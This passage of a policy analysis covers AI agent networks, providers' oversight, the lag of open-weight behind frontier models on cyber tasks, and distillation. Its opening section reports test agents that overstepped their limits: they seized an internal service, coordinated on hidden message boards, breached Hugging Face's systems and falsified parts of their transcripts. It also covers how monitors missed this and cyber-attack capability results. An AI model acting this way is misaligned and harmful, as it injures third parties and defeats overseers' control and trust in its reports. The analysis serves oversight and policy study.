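| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and added protections, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents started a new message board | OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July |
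| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | As above |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence of its agents' involvement | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the breach three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI staff had already come across earlier message boards twice, more than six weeks before the breach and again two weeks before it. They had enough information to be suspicious but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI therefore did not meet the Sight condition, which requires a provider to recognise a dangerous network before the harm occurs.

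Someone who thinks existing oversight covers what agent networks can do can fairly reply that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, agents given the same instructions and software as customers' agents were more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the test. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

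Both claims come from OpenAI, and METR did not check them. It is also easier to design a monitor for an incident after studying it. More alerts would not have been enough, because the 27 June alert reached people, who found a message board and let the test continue. A newer rule seems more useful. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This will work only if false alarms are rare enough that staff don't start dismissing alerts.

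The incident also suggests that a provider may be unable to foresee what a network will do with its model. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the board, and some of these budgets were far larger than its customers can use. That fits the argument about inference gain, although here the extra computation changed what the agents tried to do as well as what they could do.

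Some of the circumstances were unusual. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI calls the incident a rare confluence of events. Still, customers also give agents tasks the agents can't complete, usually without knowing it.

The volume of records made it hard to find out what had happened. One person reading 70,000 messages at half a minute each would need about 73 eight-hour days. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the communication. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts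 they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

OpenAI decided which events the investigators could examine. They could not examine how OpenAI detected and responded to the incident, so the timeline in the table depends on OpenAI's account. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether instances of a model had colluded. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A regulator that depends on such investigations would learn about a network long after the provider could have stopped it.

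OpenAI's response after 20 July is better evidence for the coverage view. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped six days later. It could do this because the whole network depended on models that only OpenAI held.

### Sharing evidence between companies

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. They were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another company's service, and it contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach, and had found the name of an OpenAI computer during its own investigation. Once OpenAI knew what to ask, the two companies made the connection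 within a day.

Model providers could help one another in the same way. If one provider bans a customer for attacking a hospital, another could check whether that customer, or anyone else interested in the hospital, is using its models. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers join platforms for sharing such intelligence. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, it called for more sharing across the industry and said it had notified industry partners. It did not name them or say whether any had found related activity on their services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) again reports sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

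That leaves the decision to the company that found the misuse. Filing an incident report with the state under California's SB 53 does not by itself lead other providers to check their logs. Other providers also need to learn of the misuse quickly. Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it, which would have been too late for a provider that first learned of the operation from the press.

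Sharing of this kind also begins only once somebody is suspicious. If every provider sees only a harmless-looking part of a network's work, none has a reason to warn the others. To find such a network, they would have to compare the records of customers whom nobody suspects, which would be a considerable intrusion on those customers' privacy.

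## How soon can an open-weight model replace a frontier model in a network?

On most tests, the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The "no substitute" condition, that a network cannot soon replace a model it has lost, is therefore temporary. It holds only for a network that needs abilities closed models gained in the last half year.

### How to compute a lag

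In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of four months. It measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The day's lag is the time since that earlier date.

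"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it scored higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is probably more appropriate for an operator who needs a model as good as the one they lost.

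Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). By these scores, it was five months behind the frontier. The lag grows until a better open model is released, so it would have reached six months by late May if none had followed. An operator who loses a frontier model just after a strong open release will wait less than average for an open replacement.

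Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the index leaves out unreleased closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may degrade the models' performance and inflate the measured gap.

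The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by more on CAISI's own unpublished software test than on a public benchmark (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the public benchmark, six points behind GPT-5.5, and 41.7% on the unpublished test, 36 points behind. The gap with Opus 4.8 grew less, from 12 points to 19. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

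### Lags on cyber tasks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. Both figures come from tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

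AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. In an agent network, an orchestrator might help agents follow a long plan, but it can't supply a skill that none of them has.

The institute measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But it warns against applying its figures to abilities in other fields, such as biology. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, and the institute does not claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly as they matched earlier models.

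Other measurements vary more. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the longest lag. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports the shortest, based on when a closed model first reached an open model's score on a public index. The table also includes results for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

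| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 | Digital Watch, from CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability, public index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
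| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | About 4 | The Straits Times, from CAISI's parent agency |

None of these testers sells a model, although CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI. Their estimates for GLM-5.3 still differ by two or three months, so the choice of tasks seems to matter about as much as the choice of model.

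All the cyber figures may overstate the practical gap for an attacker, who may find a somewhat weaker model that always complies more useful than a stronger one that often refuses. AISI and CAISI try to measure the most a model can do, and CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards before testing them. A criminal who rents the same model faces those safeguards. The open models offered little resistance in the tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, and the testers got round this by asking again. People who download a model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

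### Financial research and intrusion detection

An operator who replaces a model mostly cares about how well the new one does one job, and the lag on that job can differ a lot from the lag on an index. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 220 investment research questions, which resemble the work of the four-agent financial network described at the start. Finance experts wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for good answers, and three language models judged whether each answer met them. The models in the table had the same tools, including web search, company filings, market prices and a calculator.

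| Model | Weights | Criteria met | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 49.2% | $4.06 | 165 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 46.8% | $3.03 | 171 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 46.4% | $0.90 | 336 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 45.0% | $2.61 | 156 seconds |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 42.8% | $0.63 | 297 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 40.5% | $0.68 | 203 seconds |

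An operator who lost access to GPT-5.6 Sol and switched to Moonshot's Kimi K3 would lose 0.4 points, pay 70% less and wait about twice as long for each answer. Replacing Fable 5 with Kimi K3 would lower the score by 2.8 points. Opus 4.8 had been out for only 1.6 months when Kimi K3 passed it, a much shorter lag than any in the previous table. The test's 300-second time limit was shorter than Kimi K3's average time, so it may have cut some of Kimi K3's research short.

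The tools made a bigger difference than any of these replacements. With only their built-in web search, Opus 4.8 met 33.0% of the criteria and GPT-5.5 met 20.7%. With the full set of tools, they met 45.0% and 43.5%. An operator who loses access to a model keeps the scaffold, which accounts for much of the quality in this kind of work.

The study comes from Samaya AI, which builds finance agents. Its own system came first with 56.0%, so it has an interest in showing that the scaffold matters more than the model. It has no obvious reason to favour Kimi K3 over Fable 5, but a company that builds on other companies' models benefits if customers think those models are interchangeable. When asked to identify which companies to look at, even the best systems met only 33% of the criteria, so the near-tie shows that models are replaceable at a job none of them does very well.

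*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar result for security work. It compared 19 open-weight models with seven closed ones on CTI-REALM, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about an attack, searches computer logs for evidence, and writes a rule that would detect the attack.

The benchmark normally stops an agent after 70 messages and gives it no credit for unfinished work. At that limit, Kimi K3 scored 0.69, about 0.01 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference well within the margin of error. With up to 300 messages, GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, scored 0.74 for about $2. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 for $50.

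GLM-5.3-flash's lead is fragile, since it scored only 0.70 in a complete run at the higher message limit. Garg and colleagues claim only parity among the leading models. More computation can substitute for a better model. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks at the normal limit, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when it had enough to finish.

Replacement does not always save money. Kimi K3's run with the higher limit cost $32, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cost at least $9. The researchers work at Averlon, a security company, which did not enter a model of its own. They left out GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, so they showed parity with strong closed models but not with the strongest. CTI-REALM also tests defence, and a model that writes good detection rules may still be poor at breaking into systems.

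Industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

### A prediction about one attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. With a lag of four to seven months, AISI's figures imply that an open-weight model would complete it between August and November 2026, a prediction that later tests can check.

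*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot released the model's weights after the assessment was published, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

With one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It got to step 17 on average, while Mythos Preview had got to step 22 in April. So by July an open-weight model had matched the first success but not the average performance. The best closed models had also improved, reaching step 28.5 on average, and the two most capable completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

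Retries could make up for some of that unreliability. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46. Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which would cost about $1,000 at that price. Kimi K3 may cost several times as much, but that would not deter an organised criminal group. But a real company might notice the failed attempts. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave the model initial access to the network. AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

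Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of them on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports a similar result. Kimi K3 could sustain a long attack much better than GLM-5.2, but it had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest tasks.

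GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap a month later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model produced complete exploits for the same kind of Chrome flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. An open-weight model with roughly the exploit-writing ability Mythos Preview had in April was therefore available from about the end of August, within the predicted window.

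Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that the release of GLM-5.3 was dangerous, so it has some interest in the model scoring high. The Straits Times reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, more than any other openly available model it had tested. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, slightly different test. Z.ai's results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, also show a gap with Mythos 5, Anthropic's later model. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at detecting flaws but completed 130 exploit-writing tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

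Frontier models have since moved on to harder targets. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger protections and no attack route planted in it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but nobody responding to alerts, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

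OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should complete Zero Energy between January and April 2027. If none does so by the summer, that would be some evidence that the recent jumps are harder for open models to match than earlier ones were.

### Open-weight and sub-threshold are different things

Some open-weight models exceed the law's compute thresholds, though people often assume that open-weight models fall below them. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, well above the European threshold of 10^25. Many closed models also fall below that threshold.

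For the leading open-weight models up to January 2026, the two categories did mostly coincide. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
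| Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25, speculative | 144.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 |

All four open models are below the European compute threshold but score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is above it. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after that model's release, with about an eleventh of its estimated training compute. A compute threshold that covers the best closed models one year can therefore miss open models of similar ability the next.

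It is less certain whether the newest open models cross these thresholds, because Epoch AI's May 2026 table has no compute estimates for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came later. Based on the estimates for older models, Moonshot would have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 by using 1.7 times the compute of Kimi K2.5. Alibaba would have needed 2.1 times the compute of Qwen3-235B, Z.ai 2.3 times that of GLM-4.7, and DeepSeek 2.4 times that of DeepSeek-V3.2. Increases of that size are common from one generation to the next, so some of the latest models may well be above 10^25. They are much less likely to have reached California's threshold of 10^26, which would have taken 17 to 24 times the compute of the older models.

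### What a few months are worth to defenders

Even a temporary lead may be useful. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that cheaper and more efficient training lets more developers reach a given level of ability, but also lets the developers with the most computation reach new levels. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the models of a few large companies, which can test for them, warn governments and help build defences before the abilities spread. AISI makes the same argument about its own figures, describing the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

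Whether the lag gives defenders enough time depends on how quickly they act. Suppose an open-weight model can find a certain kind of flaw L months after a new closed model can. An organisation that needs d months to install the repairs is exposed for d − L months, or not at all if d is smaller than L. With a lag of five months, a software company that finishes in one month is not exposed, and a hospital that takes nine months is exposed for four. If the lag shrinks to three months, the hospital is exposed for six.

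A serious objection to the argument from lead time is that open-weight models only have to reach a dangerous level of ability once. Even if they always trail the frontier by the same amount of time, they can still pass any fixed level of danger. After Kimi K3's release, anyone able to run it had a model that could take over a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6 Astra's defeat of Zero Energy a few months later did not make a small company whose computers had not changed any safer.

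The reply is strongest for risks where defences can't improve much. Software companies can repair flaws, so breaking into a well-maintained system may keep getting harder. But nobody can make the human body resistant to a new pathogen within a few months, and people may not become much harder to manipulate either. For those risks, a lead of a few months delays the danger but does little to reduce it.

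Even in software, fixes can help the attacker. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Attackers can exploit the period between when developers publish a fix and when users receive it. A closed model's head start doesn't shorten that period unless developers use it to distribute fixes faster.

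Z.ai made some use of its own lead by launching, alongside GLM-5.3, a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. But its two-week delay leaves very little time for anyone who has to install the repairs. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

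### After access ends

When a provider cuts off a network, the wait for an open-weight replacement is usually shorter than the measured lag between closed and open models. The lag starts when a closed model can first do the network's job, which may be long before the provider acts. If a closed model could do the job in February and open models are six months behind, an operator who loses access in June waits until August, while one who loses it in October can switch at once.

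The espionage campaign run on Claude, which Anthropic stopped in September 2025, shows how long a ban can delay attackers. By June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could get as far in AISI's simulated attack as Opus 4.5, a Claude model released two months after Anthropic detected the campaign. If performance in that simulation is a fair guide, the group could probably have rebuilt its network on downloaded weights within nine months of losing its accounts. The ban may still have been valuable, since it gave the 30 or so targets nine months to improve their defences. A group that Anthropic bans today for the same thing could switch to GLM-5.2 almost immediately.

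Hugging Face had to replace a model much faster. When frontier models' safety filters blocked its analysis of the July 2026 breach, its security team switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier. The team made the switch under pressure and for an important task. But Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because its business is sharing and running open models, and nobody has measured how much better or faster a frontier model would have been. The argument from lead time depends on defenders being able to use the best closed models while attackers can't. This case counts against that argument because the access controls stopped a defender.

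Commercial withdrawals are weaker tests of whether open models can take over, because a company that loses one frontier model can replace it with another. In August 2026 OpenAI announced plans to end Cursor's access after SpaceX bought the company. The proposed date of 12 November gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare. Cursor already had experience with Moonshot's Kimi, and losing OpenAI did not by itself mean losing every closed provider. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after its launch also left other closed models on the market. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which scored 4.2 points lower on the FrontierFinance questions.

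Companies that switch by choice provide another kind of evidence. Lindy, for example, could choose when to move from Claude to DeepSeek, test the new model first and go back if the results disappointed. An operator who has lost access can't go back, and may have to accept a model that does the job worse. The cases that reach the press will also tend to be the successful ones, because a company that can't get good results from open models doesn't switch.

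The other obstacles to switching vary with the network. Prompts and tools that suit one model may not suit another, so the operator in the financial example would have to retest each of the four agents. Running Kimi K3 privately also requires expensive hardware, and an operator who rents that hardware depends on a new supplier, who might refuse to serve them.

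## Does distillation free open models from the models they learn from?

Distillation makes it cheaper for open-weight developers to catch up with closed models, but it probably offsets only part of their disadvantage in computing power. Cutting off access to closed models could therefore slow the open ones for a while, but it can't remove what a published model has already learned, and other developers can distill that model without using a closed one.

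### From probabilities to transcripts

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the original method, which dates from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a student model learns to match its teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability T(v) and the student gives it S(v), the loss at one position in the text is

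L = Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) ),

added up over all tokens v. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the teacher gives three possible words 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is about 0.085, and training moves all three of the student's figures towards the teacher's.

Customers of closed models generally can't use this method because the APIs don't reveal the probabilities it requires, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Most of what people now call distillation is training on text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote the word w, the loss is −log S(w). In the example, if w is the first word, the loss is 0.69, and the sample doesn't show what probabilities the teacher gave the other two words. With enough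 samples, the two methods push the student in the same direction, because the teacher writes the first word 70% of the time.

Developers train agents on transcripts of a teacher model at work. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) describes these transcripts as repeated cycles of thought, action and observation. For example, an agent decides to look for a file, runs a command and reads the result. The student model learns to produce the thoughts and actions, but the training loss excludes the observations because they come from the computer.

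Such transcripts cover only the situations the teacher got into, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026). A student that makes a mistake its teacher never made has no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. Qwen3's developers reported that this method needed about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success) and gave better results, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). But because it needs the teacher's probabilities, it suits developers who distill from their own models or from other people's open-weight ones.

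### What students learn

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment on whether student models can learn new facts and a new skill from a teacher. The facts were 25 tables of random digits, which a model could know only by memorising them. The skill was solving branching calculations, in which the model had to keep an early result and use it later. The students started out knowing 20 of the tables and could do only calculations without branches. Some then learned from a teacher that knew the other five tables, and others from a teacher that could do branching calculations.

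Averaged over four models, the students of the branching teacher solved 79% of calculations with structures they had never seen, compared with less than 1% for a control group. The students of the teacher with extra facts answered only 13% of single questions about the new tables, and 0.5% of questions that chained several together. Tests on real tasks gave a similar result. Scores on competition mathematics rose by 6.5 points, while recall of recent facts didn't improve.

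These students were trained with a version of the loss that swaps the teacher and the student. Facts transferred much better when Tang and Yang put the teacher first, as in the original formula. Training on a teacher's written answers also puts the teacher first, so a developer can probably acquire facts from an API, but only facts that appear in the answers. A provider can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, but it can't easily withhold the general skill at planning and debugging that it sells to every customer and that an attacker's agents also need.

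Agents that work through a computer's command line provide a more realistic test. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 on 8,100 successful transcripts from each of four teacher models, then tested teachers and students on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns per transcript | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
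|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The larger student had scored about 3.5% before this training, so all the teachers helped. Every student still scored far below its teacher. Claude was the strongest teacher but produced the weakest students, while the weakest teacher, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the best. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often DeepSeek inspected files and checked its own work. When they left those checks out of the training, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%.

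On this evidence, an open developer that lost access to Claude could switch to a better teacher. But the comparison used only tasks that all four teachers had solved, so it did not test what Claude could have taught on harder ones. Some of the researchers work at Huawei, a Chinese company with an interest in the result.

Student models can get much closer to the frontier on a narrow job. *PassNet* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to write programs that speed up a neural network's calculations. Training on 3,899 transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its score from 0.139 to 0.371, closing 86% of the gap with frontier models, which scored 0.410. The agents in a network often repeat one job, so an operator who had saved a frontier model's transcripts might be able to train a replacement after losing access to that model. Providers' terms commonly forbid using a model's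 output to build a competitor.

Results on unfamiliar tasks are more mixed. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models generalise worse than their teachers, and may solve a problem but fail its reversed version. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) attributes this to accidental patterns in the training data, which students learn along with the task. But *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distilling from a small teacher during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, made the student 0.3% worse on familiar text and 1.6% better on unfamiliar text. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers may encourage memorisation in a way that pretraining doesn't.

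Size also limits how much a student model can learn. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several sizes of Qwen2.5. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). However, *Distillation Scaling Laws* shows that a student can outperform its teacher, and that stronger teachers help only until the gap between the two becomes too large.

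### The accusations against Chinese companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, and MiniMax also targeted orchestration. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

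Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence from technical records, which it described but did not publish. None had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had unveiled K3 five days earlier. According to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering sanctions, and the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot did not comment immediately. Huang Zhenxin, who heads Kimi's enterprise business, later said that K3's improvement came mainly from an original architecture and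 that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models, as 吕 (2026) reported in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*

The timing makes the accusation harder to believe. The US government had forced Fable off the market about a month before K3's launch. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argued that Fable probably came too late to have affected K3. Moonshot could still have used Fable's outputs in a late round of fine-tuning. It could also have learned from earlier versions of Claude, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

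Bessent also claimed that US authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Outsiders would have trouble checking this for K3. The test in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) correctly identified six of seven students of DeepSeek-R1 and made no false detections when R1 was not among the candidate teachers. In a broader experiment, its accuracy was 83% for new students but only 61% for teachers on which the researchers had not calibrated it, as would be the case with Fable.

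The US State Department also argued, in an April cable, that models distilled without permission seem comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but do not match their full performance. GLM-5.2's weak result on CAISI's unpublished software test fits that description, but tuning for public tests could explain the result without any distillation.

### The open letter and Anthropic's refusal

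On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. They defended distillation as widespread and legitimate, and asked the government to address illegal extraction with targeted legal measures instead of broad bans, according to Infobae's *Las grandes tecnológicas le escribieron a Washington* (2026). OpenAI did not appear on the list until that evening. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* (2026) later counted 77 signatories, including Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* put the number at nearly 150.

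Anthropic was the only large American developer that refused to sign. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive rejects a ban on open-weight models but wants controls on chips, mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on distillation. The newspaper objects that these measures favour companies that already have computing power. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

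Both sides of the dispute accept some uses of distillation. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, and Kratsios also accepts it as a way to make smaller models, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The two sides disagree mostly about what governments should do when a company distils someone else's model without permission.

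### How much do open models owe to closed ones?

Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but gives no figure. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, so distillation would narrow that gap but not close it.

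Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. Some of it comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training method, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six.

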